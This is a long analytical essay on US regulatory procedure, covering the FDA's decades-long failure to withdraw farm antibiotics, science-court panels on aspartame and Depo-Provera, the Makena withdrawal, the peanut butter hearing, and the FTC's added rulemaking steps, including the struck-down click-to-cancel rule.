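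Low doses of antibiotics kill the more vulnerable bacteria in farm animals and leave the resistant ones to multiply. People can pick these up from meat, and the drugs a doctor would normally prescribe may then fail. An FDA task force concluded in 1972 that animals on low doses could carry resistant bacteria that could spread to people. The next year, the agency told manufacturers to submit evidence that these uses were safe or lose their approvals. As it had with ineffective drugs, the agency made the companies responsible for filling the gap in the evidence.

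The companies sent in their data, but the FDA was not satisfied. In notices published in August and October 1977, it proposed to withdraw approval for penicillin in feed and for all but a few limited uses of tetracyclines. It also offered the manufacturers a hearing.

Congress intervened within a year. According to *NRDC v. US FDA* (2014), the Second Circuit appeals court ruling that later ended the dispute, the committees controlling the FDA's budget set aside money for a study by the National Academy of Sciences. The House committee strongly hinted that the FDA should wait for the results. The academy's 1980 report was largely inconclusive, though it found that low doses made resistant *E. coli* and *Salmonella* more common in treated animals, and it recommended more research. In 1981 the Senate committee wrote that it expected the FDA to keep its proposal "in abeyance" until that research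 was finished.

Industry groups petitioned the FDA the same year to withdraw the notices, and it refused in 1983. The director of its veterinary centre said he was no less concerned than before and still thought the evidence justified the proposals, but he put them on hold pending the studies Congress wanted.

More studies and expert advice followed, but the FDA still did not schedule a hearing. In 1984 it commissioned a study from the health department in Seattle, which concluded that resistant bacteria were likely to pass from food animals to people. In 1987 the agency approached the Institute of Medicine, which found considerable indirect evidence of a hazard but could not establish a definite direct link. In 1997 experts at a World Health Organization meeting recommended that farmers stop giving healthy animals any antibiotic that doctors prescribe for people.

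Public-interest groups petitioned the agency in 1999 and 2005 to withdraw the approvals. It gave them only preliminary answers until the Natural Resources Defense Council and four other groups sued in May 2011. That November the agency denied both petitions, writing that withdrawal proceedings "would take many years and would impose significant resource demands". On 22 December it also withdrew the 1977 notices, saying it was pursuing other strategies and would have to update the evidence if it wanted to bring a case.

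### One sentence, two readings

A magistrate judge in New York, Theodore Katz, ruled against the FDA twice in 2012. In March he ordered it to start proceedings on penicillin and tetracyclines, and to withdraw the approvals unless the manufacturers could show that the uses were safe. In June he held that the agency had denied the two petitions for invalid reasons. He said the statute made the cost of a hearing irrelevant, and a voluntary programme could not replace a process Congress had made mandatory. The FDA told the court that it would need almost five years to finish the penicillin and tetracycline cases, including at least two months to search its own files.

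The appeal depended on the order of events required by one sentence of the statute. Under it, the secretary "shall, after due notice and opportunity for hearing", withdraw approval "if the Secretary finds" that, given new evidence, the drug is not shown to be safe. The environmental groups thought the FDA had made this finding in 1977, so it had to hold the hearing and, unless the companies changed its mind, withdraw the approvals. The government thought the finding could come only at the end of a hearing, and that the FDA could choose whether to begin one.

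In July 2014 the Second Circuit agreed with the government by two votes to one. Judge Lynch acknowledged that the sentence was ambiguous, but found the government's reading more natural. The groups' reading required two findings, one before the hearing and one after, and the statute mentioned only one. It would also force courts to search guidance documents, speeches and briefs to determine whether officials had privately reached a conclusion. And agencies with limited staff normally decide for themselves which cases are worth bringing. Lynch declined to say whether the long delay had been "politically-inspired foot-dragging or wise caution".

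Chief Judge Katzmann dissented. When a company first applies for approval, he wrote, the FDA must refuse any drug not shown to be safe, even if that means a long and expensive hearing. He did not believe Congress would control the agency so tightly at that stage and then leave it free to keep a dangerous drug on the market. An FDA regulation also requires the agency to offer a hearing if it finds that a drug is not shown to be safe, which plainly refers to a finding made before the hearing. He saw "a certain irony" in the agency complaining about slow procedure when it had put off starting for 37 years.

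Under Katzmann's reading, FDA officials might have published fewer doubts about drug safety if each one committed the agency to years of litigation. Under the majority's reading, they can warn the public freely, but a company can keep its approval for decades after the agency's experts have concluded that the product has not been shown to be safe.

### Why the hearings never happened

The FDA has long assumed that it must hold a formal, trial-type hearing before withdrawing an animal drug. Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that this assumption is wrong and that the FDA's inaction was based on it. The statute requires only a "hearing", and since the 1970s courts have been reluctant to read that word alone as requiring a trial. Elsewhere in the same law, Congress required decisions based on "evidence of record" for a short list of subjects, which includes the official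 definition of maple syrup but not the withdrawal of animal drugs.

She also proposes an alternative to the product-by-product approach that the FDA thought it had to follow. The main scientific question, whether it is safe to give healthy animals low doses, is much the same for every antibiotic, so the agency could answer it once in a notice-and-comment rule and apply the answer in each later case, perhaps without any individual hearing.

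Her reading of the statute is plausible but untested. An FDA regulation lists animal-drug withdrawals among the decisions that carry a right to a formal hearing, although she thinks other parts of the regulation undercut the list. Nobody in the New York litigation challenged the assumption that a formal hearing was required, and even Katzmann's dissent took it for granted. If the FDA withdrew a drug without one, a court that disagreed with her reading could make it start again, as had happened with DES. Congress could remove the doubt by changing the statute, as it did for some human drugs in 2022 after the dispute over Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth.

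In 2000 the FDA opened formal proceedings to withdraw enrofloxacin, an antibiotic used in poultry, because of concern about resistant infections in people. Heinzerling says the case took five years, which would date the withdrawal to about 2005. That is considerably longer than the 1,000-day average for early pesticide hearings, and the case covered only one drug's use in poultry. In 2011 the agency cited the experience as a reason against holding another such proceeding.

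Yet the FDA won that case, and between 1977 and 2011 it had time to hold six such five-year proceedings one after another. The length of a hearing may explain why an agency would restrict few antibiotics in that period, but it does not explain why the FDA never began the two cases it had already announced.

Pressure from Congress explains the first years better. The committees intervened soon after the notices appeared, and in 1983 the FDA said it was waiting for the studies they wanted. McCubbins and colleagues would predict something close to this, since the notices gave the manufacturers' allies time to object. But instructions in a committee report do not bind an agency as a statute does, and the last one in the Second Circuit's account dates from 1981. Industry may have kept up the pressure in less visible ways.

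The effects of scarce staff are hard to separate from the burden of the hearing itself. The FDA thought it would have to bring a separate case for each drug, with new notices and updated science, and choose the cases that would do most for public health. A bigger budget would have made this easier, as would Heinzerling's single rule if the courts had accepted it.

Disputed science mattered more than it should have. The statutory test is whether a drug is "shown to be safe", so doubt ought to count against the manufacturer. In practice, doubt also gives both sides more to argue about and makes the result harder to predict. After the DES decision, the FDA could expect a court to ask how a laboratory finding related to a real danger. For antibiotics, the agency would have had to trace resistant bacteria from the animal to the meat, to a person, and then to an infection that a drug failed to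 cure.

The FDA may also have wanted something other than a withdrawal. Lynch thought it objected to indiscriminate use of antibiotics in feed and did not necessarily consider every such use dangerous. But if a hearing went against a drug, the law would leave the agency no remedy except withdrawal. It could limit the case to particular uses, as it had tried to do with tetracyclines, but it could not just ask farmers to be more careful. Private talks with the manufacturers gave it more room to bargain.

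Heinzerling does not blame the hearing duty alone. She says the FDA had grown used to delay and repeated its old legal position without re-examining it. The law also assigns the finding that would force the agency to act to a particular official, so its scientists could publish warnings for decades without anyone making that finding. The formal hearing the FDA dreaded, with sworn witnesses and an impartial judge, might even have been the procedure most likely to end the evasion, because it would have made the agency state what it believed.

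Congress most likely stopped the hearings at the start, and the expected burden of holding them then gave the FDA a reason not to revive them. The efficacy review gives this explanation some support, because the agency dealt with thousands of products once it could refuse pointless hearings. But Congress had ordered that review, whereas its committees discouraged action on antibiotics. Makers of ineffective drugs also had to produce a specific kind of trial, and the FDA could tell from the documents when they had not. A paper hearing for antibiotics would have saved time, but it would not have given the FDA support from Congress or a similarly clear test of the evidence.

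Enrofloxacin is a closer comparison because the law, the kind of hearing and the type of danger were the same as for penicillin and tetracyclines. It suggests that the FDA could finish a formal case if it was willing to spend the time. But this is one case about one drug, and the agency would have faced many more products and farmers who relied on them if it had gone ahead with the 1977 proposals.

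### New labels in place of a withdrawal

The FDA began moving towards voluntary measures years before it gave up on the hearings. In 2003 it issued guidance on how it would judge applications for new uses of antibiotics in animals. In draft guidance in 2010, it urged farmers and manufacturers to limit antibiotics to "judicious" uses, with a disclaimer that the guidance bound neither the public nor the agency. In December 2013 it asked manufacturers to remove growth promotion from the labels of "medically important" antibiotics, meaning those that matter in human medicine. Farmers would need a vet's oversight to use these drugs in feed or water for other purposes.

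The manufacturers largely went along with it. The government told the appeals court in 2014 that their response had been "overwhelmingly cooperative", and the limits took effect in January 2017. The formal cases that Katz ordered in 2012 would have ended at about the same time, if the FDA's estimate of almost five years was right and nobody had appealed. Bargaining saved the agency a great deal of work, but perhaps not much time compared with starting a hearing promptly. The limits also covered every medically important antibiotic, whereas the formal cases covered only penicillin and tetracyclines.

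Farm Forward's *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), an advocacy group's analysis of FDA and industry data, reports that sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals dropped by a third between 2016 and 2017. Sales had peaked in 2015, so part of the decline came before the new limits applied. Manufacturers and farmers may have been preparing for the limits, or they may have had other reasons to cut back.

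Sales then levelled off. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* that sales were 6.2 million kilograms in 2022 and 6.1 million in 2023. According to the FDA (2024), the 2023 figure was 37 percent below the 2015 peak, which implies peak sales of about 9.7 million kilograms.

The FDA's newest annual report shows that sales rose by 16 percent in 2024 to about 7.1 million kilograms, which is 27 percent below the peak. The agency cautions that sales can change with animal health, herd sizes and farming practices, and that they do not measure how much of a drug farmers use. EWG, an environmental advocacy group, counters in *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026) that meat production rose by less than 1 percent. This makes larger herds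 an unlikely explanation, but a disease outbreak could still have raised sales. One year of data is also too little to tell whether the earlier gains are disappearing.

Sales trends for different animals suggest that the new labels were only one cause of the change. After adjusting for the animals' weight, Farm Forward calculates that antibiotic sales between 2016 and 2024 fell by 55 percent for chickens, 17 percent for cattle and 13 percent for pigs, but rose by 14 percent for turkeys. The same federal limits applied to all four, so differences in disease, farming methods or meat buyers' demands must account for much of the variation. Some of the fall in sales for chickens might have happened without the FDA.

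The FDA's 1977 proposals would have gone further than the voluntary limits for the drugs they covered, because they dealt with disease prevention as well as growth. Under the voluntary limits, a farmer can still give penicillin or a tetracycline to a healthy flock to prevent disease, under a vet's oversight. In some cases, the farmer could be giving much the same drug in the same feed for a different stated purpose. Penicillins and tetracyclines made up about 90 percent by weight of the medically important antibiotics sold for turkeys in 2024, and tetracycline sales for turkeys rose by 65 percent that year.

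Many of the labels also set no defined limit on how long such use may last. In 2026 the FDA said this was true of more than 100 antibiotics for feed, and it asked the manufacturers to add a limit voluntarily.

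## Aspartame, Depo-Provera and Makena: scientific disputes heard like trials

The FDA has put three products through something close to a trial, though it never held its hearing on farm antibiotics. Panels of outside scientists heard the evidence on the sweetener aspartame in 1980 and the contraceptive injection Depo-Provera in 1983. Neither could be sold for the disputed use until its case ended. Doctors were already prescribing the third product, the premature-birth drug Makena, when the FDA proposed to withdraw it in 2020, and they could continue for another two and a half years.

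### The science court

The first two hearings resembled a "science court", the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's idea for settling public arguments between experts. Kantrowitz (1993), in *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public*, dates his first proposal to 1967. A presidential task force worked out an experimental version in 1976.

Under that plan, scientists on each side of a dispute would act as advocates. They would state the facts they thought they could prove and challenge each other's claims, much as lawyers cross-examine witnesses. A separate panel of scientists would act as judges and rule on what was known and what was not. The judges would not recommend policies, and their findings would hold only until new evidence appeared. They might decide, for example, whether a chemical had caused tumours in rats, but Congress or an agency would decide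 whether anyone could sell it.

In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk objects that people can't debate the science without considering what they will use it for. The aspartame case partly supports her, because the scientists involved agreed on most of the data but disagreed about whether it was good enough.

### Three scientists and a sweetener

The FDA's version was the Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of three scientists that could replace a formal hearing. According to ACUS, the board's decision had the same legal status as an administrative law judge's, so it would stand unless the FDA commissioner overruled it.

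The FDA first approved aspartame in July 1974, for dry foods only. Two critics objected: John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how some amino acids damage animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer. They gave up their right to a formal hearing in exchange for a board. Formal hearings then had a backlog of about six months, according to GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors. It took more than four years for the board to meet.

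The board's procedure caused little of that wait. FDA investigators had found problems in research by the manufacturer, G.D. Searle, so the agency suspended aspartame's approval in December 1975. The FDA then audited three aspartame studies itself, and a group of university pathologists audited twelve more. The auditors found flaws, but the FDA concluded that it could still rely on the results.

Olney and Turner, Searle, and the FDA's Bureau of Foods each nominated five scientists. The acting commissioner chose one from each list: the pathologist Peter Lampert from Olney and Turner's, the nutritional biochemist Vernon Young from Searle's, and the neuroanatomist Walle Nauta, who chaired the board, from the Bureau's. The FDA asked the board whether aspartame might cause brain damage and whether it might cause brain tumours in rats, the only two questions a science court would have considered,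 and also whether the agency should allow aspartame in food.

The hearing began on 30 January 1980 and lasted three days. The Bureau sided with Searle and defended the original approval. Jasanoff (1993) notes in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* that scientists, not lawyers, asked all the questions.

The board rejected the first objection fairly easily. Aspartame contains phenylalanine, an amino acid that can cause intellectual disability if its level in the blood stays too high. According to the FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), an adult would have to swallow about 600 tablets at one sitting to reach even the cautious limit for pregnant women.

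The tumours were harder to dismiss. In one of Searle's two main studies, rats ate aspartame for two years at four different doses.

| Group | Rats | Brain tumours |
|---|---|---|
| No aspartame | 120 | 1 |
| Lowest dose | 80 | 4 |
| Second dose | 80 | 1 |
| Third dose | 80 | 5 |
| Highest dose | 80 | 2 |

The number of tumours does not rise steadily with the dose. But the board counted five tumours at the two lower doses combined and seven at the two higher ones, and thought this might be a real trend. It also believed that two treated rats had died with tumours at 8 and 16 weeks, which would be suspiciously early. In the other study, 3.5 percent of the untreated rats had brain tumours. The board called that rate "bizarre" and discounted the study. In October 1980 it revoked the approval until Searle did more tests.

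### The commissioner's reversal

Searle and the Bureau replied in writing that the two rats had died at about 69 and 76 weeks, which exposed a factual error the board had made despite three days of expert questioning. They also objected to combining the doses, because anyone who tries enough ways of grouping the data will eventually find a trend by chance.

Arthur Hull Hayes, who had been commissioner for less than three months, accepted both points and approved aspartame in July 1981. He also discounted one unusual tumour in the highest-dose group, because the rat had died at 12 weeks old, after only eight weeks on aspartame, and this kind of tumour usually begins before birth. On the "bizarre" rate, he cited National Cancer Institute figures of 8 brain tumours in 368 untreated rats of the same strain. Searle had found 7 in 356 across its untreated groups, almost the same proportion.

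Five of his own advisers examined the tumour question, and three of them did not think that Searle had proved aspartame safe. UPI (1987) quotes a memo in which one of the three, the statistician Satya Dubey, called the tumour data "worrisome". The statisticians calculated that Searle's studies had only a 27.9 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent increase in the tumour rate. To raise that to 90 percent, Searle would have needed 320 rats of each sex in every dose group instead of 40. Other advisers thought the high doses made up for the small groups, since some rats had eaten 300 to 400 times the acceptable daily intake for people.

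The law required "reasonable certainty" that aspartame was harmless, and Searle had the burden of proof. Nobody could calculate from the rat data how large a chance of missing a danger reasonable certainty allowed. That was partly a policy question, and the board and Hayes answered it differently.

The hearing made the disagreement much clearer. Readers of the two decisions can see which assumptions matter, such as the normal tumour rate and the treatment of the one unusual tumour. But the board refused to consider how well Searle had carried out its experiments, which Turner wanted to raise, saying it could not inspect the quality of every study. The critics produced a photograph of animal feed with large lumps of a chemical that aspartame breaks down into, and the rats might have avoided eating the lumps. Hayes later found that this feed had never gone to the rats. A formal hearing might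 have examined who mixed the feed and how, so the critics may have lost something when they gave one up.

The board didn't end the controversy either. Turner was still fighting the approval in 1987, and 12 of the 69 researchers who answered a GAO questionnaire had major concerns about aspartame's safety. Nauta, a board member, admitted the error about the two rats. He still saw no reason to withdraw the approval, although he would have liked "a little more irrefutable proof". Another member thought Searle had answered the board's questions.

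Jasanoff argues that adversarial hearings encourage experts to attack each other's work when they might otherwise negotiate a shared view. She contrasts aspartame with sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe allergic reactions and some deaths. An expert panel drafted a report recommending warning labels, but after a public meeting it instead advised the FDA to ban sulfites in some foods, especially fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA's partial ban met no serious opposition. But the sulfites panel had an easier problem, because it could protect sensitive people by banning only some uses. The FDA treated any additive that caused cancer as unsafe at every dose, which left much less to negotiate about aspartame.

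Aspartame stayed off the market for seven years after its first approval, but only about 18 months passed between the start of the hearing and the final decision. Searle had good reason to keep that period short. It sued on the day the board ruled, to stop the commissioner from delaying, and then agreed not to press the case until June 1981. Hayes's advisers worked to that deadline. Pesticide makers with products already on sale had reason to prolong their proceedings.

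### Depo-Provera's longer wait

Upjohn, the maker of Depo-Provera, requested the second board after the FDA refused in 1978 to approve the drug as a contraceptive. The agency announced the board in July 1979 but did not appoint its members, Weisz, Ross and Stolley, until September 1981. Their *Report of the Public Board of Inquiry on Depo-Provera* describes a five-day hearing in January 1983, at which the World Health Organization and women's health groups spoke as well as the two parties. The board then had six pathologists re-examine tissue from monkeys that had developed tumours of the womb, and held a second hearing in August to discuss the results. By the end, the documents filled 54 feet of shelving.

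The FDA had asked the board seven questions. Some were scientific, such as whether tumours in beagles and monkeys meant that women were at risk. Others were about policy, such as whether approval would lead doctors to use the drug for purposes that nobody had shown to be safe.

The board recommended against approval in October 1984. It found that the animal results could not be dismissed without conclusive evidence, and that the data on women were too poor to confirm or refute the danger. According to Multinational Monitor's *The Case Against Depo-Provera* (1985), the board described most of Upjohn's studies as "uncoordinated" and "haphazard".

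British regulators reached a different result. According to a minister quoted in Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament, Britain refused to license Depo-Provera for long-term use in 1982, and a special panel then reviewed the evidence at a public hearing in 1983. He understood that the panel's evidence included what the American board had considered. By 1992 the drug was on sale in Britain and dozens of other countries.

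Upjohn withdrew its American application in September 1986. The article *Depo Provera* reports that the company planned to return with World Health Organization research that had found no increased risk of cancer of the breast, liver or lining of the womb. An FDA advisory panel recommended approval in June 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Panel Backs Contraceptive's Approval* (1992). Green's *Contraceptive Risk* dates the approval to the same year.

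The board may still have been right in 1984, since it had said only that the evidence was inadequate. It left a detailed public record of the gaps, but more argument would not have filled them. In the meantime, American women had no approved access to a contraceptive that women elsewhere could get. The board's report came five years after the FDA announced the board, which had no members for more than the first two years.

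ACUS reviewed both cases in 1985 and thought better management could have avoided much of the cost and delay. It recommended appointing the chair at the start, giving boards more administrative help and keeping scientific questions separate from policy as far as possible. It also encouraged EPA and other agencies to try similar panels, although the FDA had used its own procedure only twice.

### Makena, on sale while the experts argued

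Makena reached the market through accelerated approval. This route is for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening conditions (Herder 2023, *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*). Under it, the FDA accepts earlier or less direct evidence than usual, and the company normally has to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

The trial behind Makena's approval in February 2011 included 463 women who had previously given birth too early. About 37 percent of those who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those who took a placebo. The FDA considered this reduction in early births reasonably likely to mean healthier babies, but the company still had to show that it did.

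The confirmatory trial was much larger, with about 1,700 women, and it found almost no difference between Makena and a placebo. About 11 percent of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent of those on the placebo. Between 5 and 6 percent of the babies in each group died or had serious complications.

In October 2019 an FDA advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawing Makena. The minority wanted the drug to stay on sale while the company ran another trial. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company requested a hearing, which took place in October 2022.

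At the hearing, the drug centre and Covis, which by then owned Makena, argued before a panel of advisers and could question each other's speakers. Covis pointed out that the first trial had enrolled American women at high risk, while most of the women in the second lived in Russia or Ukraine. It wanted to keep selling the drug to high-risk patients while it studied them further. The drug centre replied that the second trial had shown no benefit even for high-risk women or for Americans. The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market.

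| Event | Date | Time Makena then stayed on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | February 2011 | 12 years 2 months |
| Confirmatory trial results announced | March 2019 | 4 years 1 month |
| First advisory vote | October 2019 | 3 years 5 months |
| FDA proposes withdrawal | October 2020 | 2 years 6 months |
| Hearing | October 2022 | Under 6 months |
| FDA withdraws approval | April 2023 | None |

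The change from 9–7 to 14–1 suggests that the hearing helped to settle the question, but the panels had different members and the second had three more years of analysis, so the questioning may not explain all of the change. In March 2023, a month before the final decision, Covis offered to withdraw the drug but wanted time to wind down sales. The hearing took three days, but the parties waited two years for it, and meanwhile pregnant women could receive weekly injections of a drug that had failed its main test.

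### A procedure without the hearing

On 29 December 2022, ten weeks after the Makena hearing, a new law changed how the FDA withdraws accelerated approvals. The agency must still explain its proposal and take public comments. The company can meet the commissioner or a deputy, and can appeal in writing to an official who had no part in the proposal. It can also ask for an advisory committee if none has already considered the matter, but it no longer has a right to a hearing like Makena's. The new procedure resembles the paper hearing that ACUS had wanted for pesticides.

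Congress also tried to make failed drugs easier to identify. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months.

The FDA first used the new withdrawal procedure on Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It had granted accelerated approval in February 2021, but the confirmatory trial failed. The agency proposed withdrawal in July 2023, the company appealed, and the agency issued its final decision in February 2024. The process took about seven months, compared with thirty for Makena. But the company had stopped marketing Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so it had little to gain from delay.

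## Consumer protection rules and the cost of added rulemaking steps

Unlike the hearings on aspartame and Makena, the FDA's 1970 rule on clinical trials set out in advance what every drug maker had to prove. An approval regime needs general rules like this to specify which products require permission, which tests a firm must run and what counts as a pass. American agencies usually write such rules through notice-and-comment, which some proposals for AI licensing would waive, but Congress has sometimes required much more procedure.

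### Three percentage points of peanuts

From 1938 the FDA could set "standards of identity", official recipes that a food had to follow to carry a familiar name. *Rulemaking on a Record* (Hamilton, 1972) explains that the agency had to hold a formal hearing before it issued several important kinds of rule. Objections suspended the disputed rule until the hearing ended, so food companies could keep their recipes in the meantime.

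In 1959 the FDA proposed a standard for peanut butter that would limit how much oil, sweetener and stabilizer manufacturers could add. According to the FDA's *Food Standard Innovations*, a history of food standards, a revised proposal in 1961 called for 90 percent peanuts, and the makers of Skippy, Jif and Peter Pan joined the dispute. The two sides turned out to be only three percentage points apart.

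The hearing ran from the autumn of 1965 into the following spring. Its transcript is 7,736 pages long, according to Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*. The FDA got the 90 percent standard it wanted, but Boyce (2016), in *When does it stop being peanut butter?*, dates the final standard to 1970, after a federal appeals court had rejected the industry's challenges. Among writers who cite Hamilton's study, some say the proceeding took nine years and others say more than ten, apparently because some stop counting before the appeal.

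The case became the standard argument against making rules by formal hearing. In *Rethinking Formal Rulemaking*, law professor Nielson (2014) thinks this is unfair, noting that the FDA waited more than six years to hold the hearing, partly because its officials considered peanut butter unimportant. The parties then needed only 30 days to present their evidence.

On those figures, the hearing took up a small part of the eleven years. But an agency that dreads a hearing has a reason to put it off, as the FDA did with farm antibiotics, so the procedure may have caused some of the six-year wait. The FDA also ran its hearings badly. ACUS's *Rulemaking on a Record by the Food and Drug Administration* (1971) found that the agency had not adopted methods that other agencies used to manage large cases. ACUS wanted witnesses to submit their testimony in writing, and the presiding official to establish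 before the hearing what the parties disagreed about and limit cross-examination to those points. It also wanted companies with the same interests to share a lawyer for questioning witnesses.

ACUS still thought the underlying statute "probably unwise", and a year later it recommended that Congress never require trial-type procedures for rules except to settle issues of specific fact. The dispute over peanut butter illustrates the reason for this limit. An FDA official summed it up as the question of when a product stops being peanut butter. The answer depends on what shoppers expect the name to mean, which cross-examining a food chemist does little to establish.

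Nielson replies that the line between specific and general facts is often unclear, and that experts make more careful claims when they know an opponent will question them. He would save formal hearings for the most complex, costly and controversial rules. The peanut butter hearing did have one benefit of the kind he describes. Ruth Desmond, who had co-founded a consumer group after her husband developed cancer, attended it to argue for peanut butter made of "just peanuts and salt". She valued hearings because experts there aired disagreements about the risks of additives, which newspapers and food labels rarely mentioned.

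After the dispute, the FDA turned away from official recipes and towards nutrition and labelling standards.

### The steps Congress gave the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. It can sue one company at a time, or it can write a rule for a whole industry. Before 1975 it wrote its rules through ordinary notice-and-comment. The Magnuson-Moss Act of that year added hearings and cross-examination, and Congress added more steps in 1980, when it thought the agency had become too aggressive. Lubbers (2015), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, sets out the combined procedure, which ran roughly as follows:

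1. The FTC publishes an advance notice that describes the problem, its aims and the possible alternatives, and invites suggestions. It sends a copy to one committee in each house of Congress.
2. It sends the proposed rule to the same committees 30 days before publishing it.
3. It publishes the proposal with the exact text, its reasons and a preliminary regulatory analysis. The analysis estimates the benefits and harms of the rule and of each reasonable alternative.
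4. If anyone asks for an oral hearing, an independent officer presides over one. Where the parties dispute important facts, those whom the rule affects may cross-examine witnesses.
5. FTC staff write a report on the evidence, and the hearing officer recommends a decision. The public then has at least 60 days to comment on both documents.
6. The FTC issues the rule with a final regulatory analysis. It must also state how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and how the rule will affect small businesses and consumers.
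7. A company can challenge the rule in court, where the judges look for substantial evidence. It can also complain that the FTC wrongly denied it a chance to cross-examine.

The 1980 law required the advance notice, the early warning to Congress and the two economic analyses. These requirements closely fit McCubbins and colleagues' theory of political control.

ACUS studied the 1975 procedure at Congress's request and concluded in 1980 that it was "not an effective means of controlling an agency's discretion", but Congress kept it.

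### Five years or ten months

Lubbers, a law professor at American University, compared how long the FTC took to make rules with and without these steps, using the rules' publication dates. He could include ordinary notice-and-comment rules made after 1980 because Congress had exempted certain subjects from the added steps.

| Procedure | Rules | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1975 steps applied | 10 | 1,086 days |
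| New rules with the added steps | 7 | 2,035 days |
| Amendments with the added steps | 9 | 1,922 days |
| Notice-and-comment, 1993–2009 | 12 | 287 days |

The last row stands out most because the same agency made those rules in about a seventh of the time. Even at that speed, the FTC often held public workshops that the law did not require, and when it revised its telemarketing rule in 2002 and 2003, it dealt with 64,000 comments in 364 days.

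The comparison is slightly uneven because Lubbers timed amendments that began with an advance notice from that notice, but timed the notice-and-comment rules from the proposal. If all are timed from the proposal, using the dates in his footnotes, the amendments took about 1,560 days on average, still more than five times as long as the notice-and-comment rules.

A larger difficulty is that Congress had chosen the subjects of the twelve quick rules and often settled the main policy itself. The quickest, on labels for recycled oil, took 64 days from proposal to final rule in 1995 and followed Congress's instructions in a 1975 law. The slowest, on spam email, took 1,105 days, and Congress had left the FTC free to decide whether to write a rule at all. Some of the time saved therefore probably came from clear instructions.

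Three of the seven new rules, on eyeglasses, home insulation and vocational schools, came out before the 1980 law and took 1,037 days on average, slightly less than the older rules had. The other four averaged more than seven years. The steps added in 1980 may not have caused the difference, because the FTC had proposed three of those four rules in 1975 or 1976, and any rule from those years that was still unfinished in 1980 was already slow. Of the three faster rules, courts threw out the one on vocational schools and sent nearly all of the one on eyeglasses back to the FTC.

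Averages for finished rules leave out the proceedings that never produced a rule. Lubbers found six of these, on subjects such as hearing aids, health spas and antacid advertising, and they lasted more than eight years on average. Between 1980 and 2015 the FTC started only one new rule under the full procedure, and that one grew out of an older rule. It mostly published non-binding guides instead. But the procedure does not fully explain why the FTC started so few rules, because President Reagan took office the year after the 1980 law and his appointees had little interest in writing new ones.

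The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) own regulations had required a staff report and 60 days of comment on it, so the agency could drop both steps without asking Congress. The FTC's *Revisions to Rules of Practice* (2021) rewrote those regulations to make rulemaking more efficient. Christine Wilson, then a commissioner, objected in a speech that fast-tracking consumer protection rules undermined what Congress had intended. The FTC could not change the steps required by statute, and its best-known recent rule failed because of one of them.

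### Click-to-cancel

In October 2024 the FTC voted three to two to adopt its "click-to-cancel" rule, which required companies to make a subscription as easy to cancel as it was to start. It expanded a 1973 rule that covered plans such as book clubs, where the company keeps sending goods unless the customer refuses them. The FTC had issued an advance notice in 2019 and a proposal in 2023, and it received more than 16,000 comments.

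The statute requires the preliminary regulatory analysis only for certain rules, including any that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC estimated that its rule's effect would be smaller, so it did not publish a preliminary analysis. Trade associations disputed the estimate at the hearing, and the presiding administrative law judge agreed that the effect would exceed $100 million. The FTC still published only a final analysis, along with the finished rule.

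On 8 July 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule, six days before companies had to comply with its main provisions. The judges did not decide whether the rule was good. They held that the final analysis could not make up for the missing preliminary one, because companies had lost the chance to argue about costs and alternatives before the FTC decided. They also worried that an agency could avoid the step by starting with an unrealistically low estimate.

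The missing document was a safeguard because it would have shown companies which cheaper alternatives the FTC had considered and why it preferred its own. It is less clear whether the document would have changed the rule, since the companies had already submitted their own evidence on costs and the majority of commissioners had heard it. The FTC could have published the analysis for comment after the judge's finding, which would probably have taken some months. But that would have delayed the decision past the November 2024 election and most likely left it to a new majority.

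The rule also shows that added steps can do damage even when a proceeding is not especially slow. The FTC adopted it about nineteen months after proposing it, much faster than Lubbers's averages. But each required step gave opponents another possible ground for a lawsuit, and the FTC could not fix a mistake made at the proposal stage once the rule was final.

The FTC could still pursue the same conduct in other ways. A 2010 law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires companies that sell subscriptions online to provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC had used it to sue Amazon in 2023, alleging that the company signed people up for its Prime service without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, and agreed to make cancelling easier. The FTC also sued Uber over its subscription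 service in April 2025, and the dating company Match Group paid $14 million to settle a similar case that August.

The Amazon settlement was larger than most companies would ever have paid under the rule, and it came less than three months after the court's decision. However, it bound only Amazon. Unlike the 2010 law, the rule would have covered subscriptions sold offline. The law's requirement that cancelling be "simple" is also easier to dispute than the rule's requirement that it be as easy as signing up. Without the rule, a small company that the FTC is unlikely to sue has less reason to change its website.

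In December 2025 the FTC asked for comments on a petition to bring the rule back. Early in 2026 it returned to the first step in the procedure, an advance notice.

### Wider evidence on delay

Lawyers call the general version of this complaint ossification. The theory holds that Congress, presidents and courts have added so many requirements to rulemaking that agencies now write rules slowly or give up on them. In 1993 ACUS reported that informed observers generally agreed the process had become less effective and more time-consuming. Researchers who counted rules and measured how long they took have found less support for the theory than this consensus suggests.

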